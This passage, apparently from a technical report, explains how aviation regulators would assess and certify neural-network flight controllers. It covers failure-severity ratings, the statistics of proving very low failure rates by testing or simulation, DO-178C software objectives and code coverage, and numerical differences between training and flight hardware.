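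In cruise, the crew would probably have time to disconnect the autopilot, although the aircraft would lose 1,000 feet, a common vertical gap between airliners, in 40 seconds. During an approach in cloud, the same wrong target could kill everyone aboard. The FAA expects applicants to account for the phase of flight, which can make a rating worse, so the rating depends on the phases in which the company allows the function to operate. A version that works only in cruise might be rated major, at DAL C, while one that guides the aircraft down to the runway would more likely be rated hazardous or catastrophic, at DAL B or A, unless separate equipment catches its errors.

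In the third design, a network only gives advice. It recommends a cruising level, as the Collins Aerospace network does, and the crew decides whether to request it. A bad recommendation wastes fuel or causes a little extra work, which suggests a minor rating and DAL D. The FAA's sample ratings for light aircraft also rate weather displays as minor, even when they mislead, because pilots use them for planning and not for close manoeuvring. A misleading traffic display can be rated minor or major, depending on what its alerts are for.

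A display can also be high-risk. A misleading reading on the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down, is classified as catastrophic because a pilot in cloud has to fly by that instrument. A learned version could need DAL A on a jet even with no connection to the elevator.

### Counting on the pilot, and other mistakes

An applicant may rate a failure as less severe because the crew would notice and correct it, but the FAA attaches conditions. The applicant must verify that the aircraft indicates the failure in every relevant situation, that the crew will recognise the indication, and that they can reasonably be expected to respond correctly in time. The response must not require exceptional skill or strength, or interfere with other safety tasks.

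The FAA does not consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors, so an applicant cannot argue that pilots will catch 99 per cent of a network's faults. If the response a fault requires from the crew is reasonable, the analysis assumes that they make it; otherwise, the applicant has to change the task or the system. The applicant also cannot rely on a reasonable crew response to make up for unsound design.

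Assuming that a pilot will react in time is probably the most dangerous mistake in the assessment, and it contributed to Boeing underrating a hazard on the 737 MAX. In 2020, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on how applicants document failure modes and pilot response times, and the 2024 circular does so.

Pilots may be a weaker safeguard for a learned controller than for a conventional one. A broken actuator can leave a control surface stuck and set off a warning, but a network in an unfamiliar situation may keep sending smooth commands that are wrong. Without an independent check, the crew could detect the error only from the aircraft's motion. The X-62A's safety pilots were test crews watching for trouble, so its record doesn't show how well an airline crew would respond, since that crew might meet the problem after hours of uneventful flight.

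Other mistakes also produce ratings that are too low:

- **Averaging over the flight.** If a failure matters only during landing, the applicant has to meet the limit for the landing itself and cannot dilute the risk with hours of cruise.
- **Treating optional equipment as harmless.** The rating does not depend on whether a rule requires the system. The FAA notes that automatic flight systems, which are not always required, can have catastrophic failure conditions.
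- **Looking at functions one at a time.** If one airspeed sensor feeds both the network and the pilot's display, a false reading can make the network fly wrongly and hide the problem from the pilot. Conditions that rate as minor or major separately can be catastrophic together.

### Looser limits for small aircraft

The FAA does not expect a four-seat aircraft to be as safe as an airliner. When it rewrote the rules for small aeroplanes, it described this approach, which it calls the safety continuum, as a balance between an acceptable level of safety and the burden on society of achieving it (FAA, 2016). The 2011 circular for small aircraft, which the FAA lists as active, quantifies this approach.

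| Class | Typical aircraft | Limit for a catastrophic failure condition, per flight hour | DAL of the main system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in a million | C |
| II | Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 pounds | 1 in 10 million | C |
| III | Over 6,000 pounds | 1 in 100 million | B |
| IV | Small commuter airliners | 1 in a billion | A |

The derivation has the same form as Concorde's. Light single-engined aircraft had about one fatal accident per 10,000 flight hours in poor visibility. System failures caused about a tenth of these, and the FAA assumed ten catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft instead of 100. The limit for each condition is therefore 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

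Cost was a large part of the reason. Better displays and warnings can prevent accidents, but few owners of light aircraft would buy them at airliner prices. The FAA reports that a study of Capstone, its programme for testing new avionics in Alaska, found that the four classes significantly improved safety and lowered accident rates.

A learned inner loop in a Class I aircraft would still have a catastrophic failure condition, but the limit on its probability would be a thousand times looser and the grade would be DAL C. EASA at first planned to exclude machine learning from the two grades just above that, although it makes its own decisions about small aircraft.

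A small aircraft could lose this advantage if it is fitted with computer-driven controls, learned or not, because they could add many catastrophic failure conditions. The FAA warns that a small aircraft with considerably more than ten such conditions, complex systems and advanced technology may face tighter limits and higher DALs. The ban on single failures that cause catastrophic conditions also applies to all four classes.

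The FAA has suggested that a lower assurance level, DAL D, may be enough for small-drone systems that could cause a loss of control. It also wants to start with functions whose failure would be minor, then move to critical ones.

Small size alone does not qualify an aircraft for the looser limits. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas. A learned inner loop in a four-seat air taxi would then face the same limit as one in a regional jet.

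## Showing by test that failures are rare enough

If the network in the regional jet's inner loop could cause a catastrophe, the company has to show that this will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Flying the controller for a long time and counting the failures works well for moderate failure rates, but not for a rate this low.

### The arithmetic of failure-free flying

Suppose the controller fails at a constant rate of p per flight hour. The chance that it flies t hours without failing is then e^(−pt), which shrinks as t grows. The tester wants to rule out a failure rate of p or worse, and accepts a small chance α that a bad controller got through the test by luck. Setting e^(−pt) equal to α and solving for t gives

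hours needed = ln(1/α) / p

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the customary 95 per cent confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so the tester needs three hours of failure-free flying divided by the rate to rule out. The table applies this to the limits for the different failure conditions.

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft flying without pause |
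|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 4 months |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 34 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 3,400 years |

Even to match a human record of one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, whether or not that is the right target, a company would need to fly about 300,000 test hours without a fatal accident, or about 470,000 with one. Real test programmes are far shorter. Airbus flew 900 hours to certify the A321XLR. Without a failure, that would rule out only failure rates worse than about one in 300 hours.

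The same reasoning applies to attempts as well as hours. Lockheed Martin reported 27 AI-controlled interceptions by the X-62A in 2026. Even if all 27 succeeded, a controller that fails one interception in ten would complete 27 in a row about 6 per cent of the time, so the record does not rule out a failure chance of about 10 per cent. The company also refers to AI "agents", so more than one controller may have flown the 27 interceptions.

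Strigini (2021) cites a RAND Corporation calculation that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they kill no more than about one person per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles per hour, or 11 million hours in total. Showing that an airliner meets the limit for catastrophic failures would take about 270 times as many hours.

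*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95 per cent confidence" means a controller worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that the controller has a 95 per cent chance of being safe. The formula also assumes that the test hours resemble the hours in service, so a thousand hours in calm weather provide little evidence about icing.

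### Two papers from 1993

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center first asked how software can have a failure rate at all, since it doesn't wear out. They reasoned that the randomness comes from the unpredictable inputs an aircraft feeds its computers, which occasionally expose a flaw that was there from the start. A neural network with fixed weights fits this description well.

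*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) uses a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than the limit of one per billion flight hours. It calculates that, at the target rate, a tester should expect to wait 1.14 million years for a single failure with one test unit, or 11,415 years with 100 units.

Two shortcuts did not help:

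- **Repair and extrapolate.** Testers fix each fault as it appears, plot the improvement and project it forward. In an older experiment, one program's failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.
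- **Separate versions that vote.** Suppose three teams each write a version that fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But the true figure might be one in 10 million, and a tester could run the versions for 100 years, see no joint failure and wrongly conclude that they were independent. There is reason to be suspicious. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more coincident errors than independence would predict.

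Three networks trained separately in the same simulator would presumably have this problem too, because none of them would have trained on what the simulator leaves out.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for t₀ hours without failing. The observer should put the chance of a further t hours without failure at

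t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of surviving another 1,000. An observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without a failure before giving it an even chance of surviving a billion more.

An observer who already believed the system was reliable can be more confident after the same test. In the simplest version of the model, that earlier opinion counts as b extra hours of running without failure before the test, and the formula becomes (b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t). Someone who will test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million more without failure has to start with b = 999,000. The test then supplies a thousandth of the hours needed, and the earlier opinion supplies the rest.

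A developer might base such an opinion on its past successes. But if a method has produced n successful systems out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance that the next system fails, and learned controllers have no track record in certified airliners.

The 1985 edition of aviation's software standard, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, had already stated that no existing method of estimating the probability of remaining errors was trustworthy enough for certification. The standard therefore set out good development practice but no numerical target. Littlewood and Strigini thought this fell far short of the assurance needed, and recommended designing systems so that safety never depends on near-perfect software. They cited a guideline for British nuclear plants that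 let nobody assume safety software fails less often than once in every 10,000 times it is called on.

Conventional flight software has never passed the three-billion-hour test either. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights by 2014. Even if a function had worked on every one of them, that record alone would not have ruled out a failure rate of one in 20 million flights.

### Evidence from before the first flight

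One reply to the 1993 papers is that engineers know a good deal about a system before it flies. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, used this to explain how airliner software can be certified sensibly after so few test flights. Careful development, they argued, gives grounds for believing that the software has no serious fault at all. If P is the probability that it has none, and f is the chance of failure per flight if it does have one, the chance of n flights without failure is

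P + (1 − P)(1 − f)ⁿ

The first term stays constant as n grows. If P is 0.99, the chance of a clean record stays at or above 99 per cent however long the fleet flies.

Certifiers also want some protection in case there is a fault, and test flights provide it. When P is above 0.9, this takes roughly one test flight for every ten flights in service, by the paper's calculation. A thousand test flights would then cover about 10,000 flights in service, roughly what ten regional jets fly in six months. If those service flights go well, they justify a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on.

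This argument depends on P. For conventional software, certifiers could look up how often programs developed to the standard later turned out to have serious faults, as Rushby and colleagues proposed. Learned controllers have no such history. It is also hard to say what "no fault" means for a network trained by reinforcement learning, because nobody has specified the right command for each state. If P is wrong, the passengers on the early flights bear the risk.

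Zhao and colleagues measured how much earlier confidence is worth, using self-driving cars. In their method, called conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some engineering goal. The method then assumes the least favourable complete set of beliefs that is consistent with this statement. If the tests produce no failures, their result reduces to

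hours needed = ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

where θ is the confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is below the goal ε, and c is the confidence wanted afterwards that it is below the limit p.

The table applies this to a catastrophic failure condition. The limit p is one in a billion, the goal ε is a tenth of that, and c is 95 per cent.

| Confidence before testing | Failure-free hours needed |
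|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 94% | 210 million |
| 95% | None |

No realistic amount of test flying could raise an assessor's confidence from 94 per cent to the required 95 per cent. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will stay too high to verify. They also suggest that strong prior confidence in a car may have to come from simple safety subsystems that bring it to a stop, since engineers could verify those by conventional methods. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so it could not rely on subsystems of that kind.

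### Moving the test into a simulator

Another reply is to test faster. Butler and Finelli found that this could work for slow systems. A program that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it could be tested to their target in 16 days. But flight control software already receives ten or more inputs a second, and the tester has to check whether each answer was right.

Cheaper computing has weakened this objection. Ten thousand copies of a simulator, each running 100 times faster than real time, would complete three billion flight hours in about four months. The car industry already simulates on this scale. By 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They thought the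 main doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method of judging each result could be trusted.

A simulator can show whether the aircraft crashed or broke its limits, but it is harder to ensure that the simulator includes every condition the real aircraft will meet. Suppose that once in 10 million hours the real aircraft meets a condition that the simulator leaves out, and the controller cannot handle it. All three billion simulated hours could pass without a failure, even though in real flight the controller would fail 100 times more often than allowed. The Delft racing drone had a milder version of this problem, with crashes caused by errors that its simulator did not include. To rule out such a gap by flight testing alone, the company would again need three billion real flight hours.

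Importance sampling saves computing time by making rare conditions common in the test and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose severe windshear turns up once in 100,000 flight hours and is the only condition in which the controller could crash. The tester simulates nothing but windshear. To stay within one crash in a billion hours, the controller may crash in at most one windshear encounter in 10,000, and by the failure-free formula 30,000 clean runs are enough to show this. More generally, the tester multiplies each simulated crash by

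how often its conditions occur in reality ÷ how often they occur in the test

and averages over all the runs. A related technique, the cross-entropy method, learns from early runs which conditions to simulate more often.

The saving depends on three assumptions: that the simulator models windshear correctly, that somebody knows how often windshear occurs, and that nothing else can bring the aircraft down. If the tester never simulates a condition that would cause a crash, the estimate will be too low and nothing in the results will show the error. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that accelerated methods typically need validated simulation models or similarly detailed inputs.

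A developer can also use the simulator to search for failures. An optimisation program adjusts the gusts, sensor errors and starting position until the simulated aircraft crashes, and engineers study the crash. This is a good way to find faults and probably the most useful thing to do early in development, but it does not produce a failure rate, because the program selects conditions that cause crashes. If the search finds no crashes, the controller may be safe or the search may have been poor.

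### Counting failures in service

A company could also start with a few aircraft and use their safe operation as evidence for expanding the fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes doing this in stages that keep the accident risk acceptable. Like the similar reasoning of Rushby and colleagues, this approach needs some confidence in the system's safety at the start.

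Monitoring can expose a bad controller much faster than it can confirm an excellent one. A hundred regional jets, each flying 2,500 hours a year, would log 250,000 hours a year. If their controllers failed catastrophically once in 100,000 hours, the fleet would have two or three accidents a year, and the airline would find out within months. But it would take the same fleet 12,000 years to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours.

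The records also have to be detailed. Salako and Muhammad studied a car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a real danger. If the log lists failures without their type, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. The type is not always clear, either. A car that brakes and avoids an accident might have avoided it anyway, so somebody has to work out what would have happened without the braking. An airline would have the same difficulty whenever a pilot disconnected a learned controller.

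### Starting again after retraining

These calculations assume that the controller does not change. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They saw no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired software for a long time without failure. Retraining is more drastic than a typical repair, since it can alter every weight in the network. Zhao and colleagues treat a thorough retraining as a change in the failure rate. A cautious assessor would therefore set the count of failure-free hours back to zero.

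A company that wants 300,000 failure-free hours and has 20 test aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, needs 15 years to collect them. If it installs a retrained network every year, the count restarts each time and never passes 20,000 hours. That is only enough to show that the current network fails less than about once in 6,700 hours, however long the programme lasts. The company has to choose between improving the controller and building up its record. Research programmes sensibly choose improvement. The X-62A team kept changing the software during its dogfight tests, so those flights do not add up to the record of one controller.

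Throwing away all the old evidence seems wasteful if the new version is probably no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a way to count part of it. Its example is a self-driving car that has driven safely through winter conditions and now faces summer ones. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous, and wants to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 driving scenarios. Here, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could stand in for about 120 summer ones. If the car has also completed 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence from 84 per cent to about 90 per cent, but more winter driving would add little.

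The paper keeps the car's software the same throughout and leaves software changes to future work. An applicant with a retrained controller would also have to justify the 90 per cent, which is harder than comparing the weather in two seasons.

### Statistical certificates for AI

Some researchers propose sampling the network directly instead of counting hours. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, borrow aviation's limit of one in a billion for a general scheme of AI certification. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability δ and the range of disturbances that the network must tolerate, such as glare or a scratched lens. The developer then tests the network in four steps:

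1. Take an input that the network classifies correctly, and create many randomly disturbed copies of it.
2. For each copy, record the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), rescaling them if necessary, and use the curve to estimate how often a wrong answer would cross a set threshold.
4. Repeat this for many inputs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error.

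The developer needs no access to the network's weights and can quickly repeat the process after retraining, which avoids much of the delay of restarting a flight test. On small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, with 300 neurons each, the estimates took under 16 minutes and came within 1 per cent of exact calculations.

An error of up to 1 per cent is fine for estimating a failure rate of 5 per cent, but it is 10 million times larger than one in a billion. Levy and Perl calculate the sampling margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of samples can stray from the true average. They say that a developer can use it to work out the required sample size in advance, but do not give the number for aviation's limit. The standard form is

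n = ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

With δ at one in a billion and 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives an n of about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer testing a million samples a second would take about 73,000 years. A tester could reduce n to about 4.6 billion with the failure-free formula, which, unlike Hoeffding's inequality, uses the fact that no failures occurred.

Relying on the bell curve is harder to fix. A probability of one in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the centre of the curve. A few thousand samples can show that the scores look normal near the centre, but they contain almost nothing from that far out. Assuming that the scores stay normal there is the extrapolation Butler and Finelli warned against, from rates that testers can observe to rates that they cannot.

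The samples are also small disturbances of inputs that the developer already has, rather than flight hours, and Levy and Perl state that their certificate does not cover situations unlike those tested. They demonstrate the method on a car's emergency braking camera as a proof of concept and leave a full trial on a deployed system for later. The method evaluates one classification at a time, but a flight controller's errors can build up because each command changes the state from which it chooses the next.

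The proposal is more practical for functions whose failure would be minor. At a limit of one in 1,000, the same formula gives 2.3 million samples, which a small network can process in minutes. A developer could use the method for a network that recommends cruising levels, if the disturbances in the test match the errors the network will encounter in flight.

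## Meeting the existing software standard

Regulators approve conventional flight software by examining how the company developed it, normally against the standard DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, issues it as ED-12C. The standard is optional. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* allows a company to use another method if it ensures an equivalent level of software safety and EASA approves it.

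### Why software has no failure rate

A safety assessment adds up failure rates for physical parts but includes no number for software. This practice assumes that developing software at the right assurance level gives enough confidence that no software design error will contribute to a hazard, according to *Final Report AFE 87* (2020) from the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI). AVSI is an industry research body at Texas A&M University, and its study of machine learning included Airbus, Boeing, several avionics suppliers, NASA and the FAA.

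As the permitted failure rate falls, a hundredfold with each more severe class of failure, the standard requires more evidence that the software is correct. But it doesn't explain how more evidence of correctness produces fewer failures per hour, a gap that Rushby (2011) called a conundrum in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. Rushby's answer is that careful development raises the probability that the software has no serious fault.

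The standard has a good safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been due to a software error. In the later 737 MAX crashes, the software that pushed the nose down worked largely as Boeing had specified. That fits Rushby's observation that most software errors come from wrong requirements, which nobody can catch by checking code against those requirements. Rushby also attributed part of this record to conditions outside the standard, including thorough accident investigation, a few experienced companies and slow technical change. A learned controller would be a large and sudden technical change.

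### From plans to tests

The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) lists the documents and activities in DO-178C. For the pitch control of the regional jet, the main steps would be:

1. The company writes plans for developing, testing and controlling the software, and presents them to the regulator.
2. It writes high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. One might be that the aircraft reaches 90 per cent of a requested pitch rate within one second.
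3. It turns these into a software architecture and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write code without further information. Here they would include the control formula, with entries such as "K₁ is 0.8 between 200 and 250 knots".
4. Programmers write the source code, and a compiler turns it into the program that runs on the flight computer.
5. Engineers review each product against the one before it. They also test the finished program against the requirements, with abnormal inputs as well as normal ones.

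The company also keeps records that link each requirement to its code and tests, a property called traceability. A reviewer who finds 0.8 in the code can follow the links up to the low-level requirement that sets it, and from there to the one-second requirement. The links have to work in both directions. Code without a requirement might do something nobody asked for, and Zietsman (2026) notes in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that it counts as a defect in the application even if it works correctly.

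DO-178C divides this work into objectives, and the DAL determines how many apply. Some require independence, meaning someone other than the developer does the checking. The counts in the table come from Rapita Systems, which sells tools for testing such software. The last column shows how much of the code the tests must exercise.

| DAL | Objectives | With independence | Required coverage of the code |
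|---|---|---|---|
| D | 26 | 5 | None |
| C | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| B | 69 | 21 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| A | 71 | 33 | Every condition within a decision (MC/DC) |

The standard's demands increase most between DAL D and DAL C. At DAL D, the company does not have to produce low-level requirements for the regulator or check the code against them. Above DAL C, the number of objectives barely rises, but independent checking becomes much more common.

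### A small network in the standard process

Suppose the learned controller has six inputs: airspeed, height, pitch angle, pitch rate, requested pitch rate and elevator position. It has two layers of 64 neurons and one output, the elevator command. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The controller has 4,673 weights and constants, but the program that does the arithmetic is only about a dozen lines long.

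Much of the existing software process works normally for learned flight control. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) reviews the objectives one by one and finds that a company could meet those for planning, version control and quality assurance at any DAL, because they do not depend on the technology. The company can also write the high-level requirements in ordinary language. For example, an engineer can test whether the aircraft reaches 90 per cent of the requested pitch rate within a second without knowing whether a formula or a network controls the elevator.

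The trouble starts with the low-level requirements, because no engineer chose the network's weights and nobody can explain why one of them is, say, −0.0413. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid part of the problem by treating the trained network itself as the low-level requirement, as companies already do with mathematical models from which they generate code. The code then traces perfectly to the network, because it multiplies by the listed weights and adds. But a weight still can't be traced up to the one-second requirement, because each weight affects many responses and each response depends on many weights. To confirm that the low-level requirements are accurate and consistent, a reviewer would have to check a list of 4,673 numbers.

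The company can document the simulator, the reward, the settings and the version of the training program that produced a set of weights. It cannot show what an individual weight is for, so traceability ends at the training run. AVSI adds that this makes it hard to rule out unintended behaviour, because engineers normally look for it by tracing the design back to the requirements. EASA has responded with learning assurance, which extends the records to the training data and process.

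A neural network's weights also seem to fit DO-178C's category of parameter data items, which are files, such as configuration tables, that change what a program does without changing its code. A company that uses this category has to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for small, simple sets of parameters and impossible for large networks.

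### Full coverage from a single test

Structural coverage is a check on the tests. Engineers write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code ran. Code that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there.

The strictest measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which applies at DAL A. The tests have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a rule disconnects the autopilot when the pilot presses a button or the airspeed sensors disagree, the tests have to show that the button and the sensor disagreement can each change whether the autopilot disconnects.

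| Test | Button pressed | Sensors disagree | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Stays connected |
| 2 | Yes | No | Disconnects |
| 3 | No | Yes | Disconnects |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the button, and tests 1 and 3 only in the sensors, so these three tests satisfy MC/DC. Tests 1 and 2 alone would be enough at DAL B, because they produce both outcomes. But if a programmer connected the second condition to a wrong signal that never changes from "no", the software would pass tests 1 and 2 and fail only test 3.

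Rushby identifies three purposes that MC/DC may serve. It makes testing thorough. It forces the company to write requirements about as detailed as the code, because tests based on less detailed requirements would miss some branches. It also exposes code that no input seems able to reach, but that can sometimes be reached and do something unintended.

Code coverage does not work as a check on the network. The only decision in the network's arithmetic is whether a neuron's sum is negative, and the program makes that decision 128 times for each command. An ordinary input makes some sums negative and others positive, so one test produces both outcomes. Because the decision has only one condition, the same test also satisfies modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). Dmitriev and colleagues quote an earlier experiment in which "a single randomly picked test input was able to achieve 100% code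 coverage". The applicant can therefore report full coverage at DAL A after one test, but the regulator learns nothing about the controller from it.

The network's important branches are in its weights. For any given input, some neurons pass on zero and the others pass on their sums. The elevator command is a linear formula in the six inputs, and the formula changes when a neuron switches between the two. The first layer alone can divide the possible inputs into as many as 83 million regions, and the second layer divides them further. If a company gave every neuron its own lines of code, one test would no longer be enough for full coverage of the code, but a modest set of tests would probably still achieve it while reaching very few of these regions.

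Researchers have proposed coverage measures for neural networks, though Dmitriev and colleagues describe such new methods as often still in their infancy. It is also hard for an applicant to justify substituting one for MC/DC. Rushby pointed out that the previous edition of the standard allowed a substitute that satisfied the intent of an objective, but did not explicitly state the intent of most objectives. A measure based on neurons might show that the tests were thorough without serving MC/DC's other two purposes.

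### What a company can still do under DO-178C

These problems do not stop an application at DAL D, because the objectives that a network fails do not apply at that level. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a company could meet every DAL D objective with standard methods if the network has fixed weights and was trained by supervised learning. The Collins Aerospace network that recommends cruising altitudes is at this level. A network is no easier to understand at DAL D, but the consequences of a failure are less severe. A network in the inner loop of a regional jet would need DAL A, and the conclusion does not cover networks trained by reinforcement learning.

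AVSI describes another option, using machine learning only as a design aid. The company could let a learning program search for the best values of K₁ and K₂, then put those values into a conventional control law and verify it by the usual methods. The aircraft would carry no neural network. The engineers would save a good deal of tedious tuning, but the aircraft would still be limited to what a conventional control law can do.

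For networks that do fly, AVSI concluded that the current guidance is "necessary but insufficient". Its members reviewed more than 150 papers and found little research on safety assurance. They identified a more basic problem than traceability, which is that data take the place of requirements when a company develops software from data. A training set may be incomplete or unrepresentative, and it does not guarantee how the software will handle inputs outside the set. Without requirements to check the design against, a company can only test the software from outside, and AVSI cites Butler and Finelli's calculation that testing alone cannot provide enough confidence.

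A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE reached a similar conclusion the following year in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns* (SAE International, 2021). The document compares the existing standards for software, hardware and systems with the way companies typically develop machine learning, and sets out what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise its concerns, which include traceability, unintended behaviour, whether the training data are sufficient, whether designers and users can interpret what the system does, and how to connect a component whose performance is statistical to equipment designed on the assumption of exact behaviour. The FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns in this document and the earlier one, and the committee went on to draft a standard for machine learning.

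Developers could instead set aside the detailed objectives and argue from their purpose. The FAA has supported work on three "overarching properties": the specified behaviour is what people want, the software meets its specification, and anything extra in it is harmless. A neural network could in principle satisfy all three. AVSI thought the approach promising but warned that the properties are no easier to demonstrate. Luettig and colleagues tried it on a system that uses neural networks to identify which lamp is plugged into an aircraft's electronics, and found several weaknesses in the case for the system.

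### The meaning of "non-deterministic"

A fixed neural network that controls an elevator normally has no random step, so the same input gives the same output. Yet people often attribute these difficulties to neural networks being non-deterministic, and Zietsman gives this as the reason aviation's requirements break down for AI. Part of the evidence comes from language models, which choose words partly at random and so can answer the same question differently.

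AVSI was more doubtful, warning that claims of repeatability may not be trustworthy even for a fixed network, because people may not fully understand its internal states. But engineers can test repeatability without that understanding, by running the same inputs many times on the flight computer and checking whether the outputs match.

Variation does enter in four ways, and there is a remedy for each.

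Training usually starts from random weights, and reinforcement learning also tries out random changes to the commands, so two runs with the same settings can produce different controllers. To get a fixed controller, the company switches off the random changes after training, chooses one set of weights and submits it for approval. It only has to show that the weights on the aircraft are the ones it tested, not that it can repeat the training exactly. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to concentrate on the fixed model. If the company wants credit for the training process, it has to qualify the training tools.

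Timing varies when programs share a processor. If another program is using the same memory, the network may finish late, and a late elevator command can affect the aircraft differently. Engineers already deal with this in other avionics by reserving processor time and memory, establishing the longest time a calculation can take, and releasing each command at a fixed moment. The network is a fairly easy case because it does almost the same arithmetic for every input. The controller here needs about 4,500 multiplications per command, so an ordinary processor is sufficient. Large networks often need graphics processors, whose many cores can add numbers in an order that varies from run to run. According to the project page for EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, researchers examined whether such processors could meet the European guidance on electronic hardware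 and multi-core processors, and identified challenges.

Online learning changes the weights in flight. The remedy is to disable it and retrain on the ground, as AVSI recommends.

The fourth source is arithmetic, because the computer that trains the network and the one that flies it can round numbers differently. Lockheed Martin's team found this in the simulated dogfights, and controlling the difference takes more work.

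### Moving a trained network onto flight hardware

The rounded result of a calculation can depend on the order of its steps. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would add 4 to 1,000 and round the result back to 1,000, and adding another 4 would again give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and then 1,008, which it would round to 1,010. Real computers keep far more digits, but a network's output comes from thousands of such sums.

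*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), from Airbus Helicopters and the French research agency ONERA, traces differences in a network's computed results to four levels of detail. A network's mathematical formula does not specify how many digits the computer keeps or what happens when a number is too large for its format. Fixing the format does not determine the order of the additions or the approximations used for functions such as exponentials. Even then, the compiler and the processor may keep extra digits for some intermediate results and not for others.

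A company could remove every difference by reproducing the training software's calculations exactly, but Valot and colleagues consider this very costly, and the work would apply to only one version of software that changes regularly. It could instead repeat all the verification on the flight computer. Their proposal is to work out how much difference is acceptable. For any input, the triangle inequality gives

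error in flight ≤ error after training + difference between the two versions

Suppose the largest error that the designers allow is R, and the largest error of the trained network in testing is E. The flight version can then differ from the trained one by up to

ε = R − E

and still meet the requirement. The engineers who build the flight version only have to compare its outputs with those of the trained network. They don't need to know the right answers.

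One of the test networks estimates a helicopter's weight. It was allowed an error of up to 1.0, on the scale of the network's output, and its largest error after training was 0.55, which left a margin of about 0.44. Other measures of accuracy left less room, and the strictest reduced the margin to 0.008. The team then ran the network on an embedded processor and compared the outputs on 4,288 test inputs. With 32-bit numbers, the largest difference was 0.0000007, more than 10,000 times smaller than the 0.008 margin. The standard 16-bit format also passed, with a difference of 0.003, but a cruder 16-bit format and 12-bit whole numbers both reached 0.02 and failed. A second network, which calculates the loads on an aircraft, also passed easily with 32-bit numbers.

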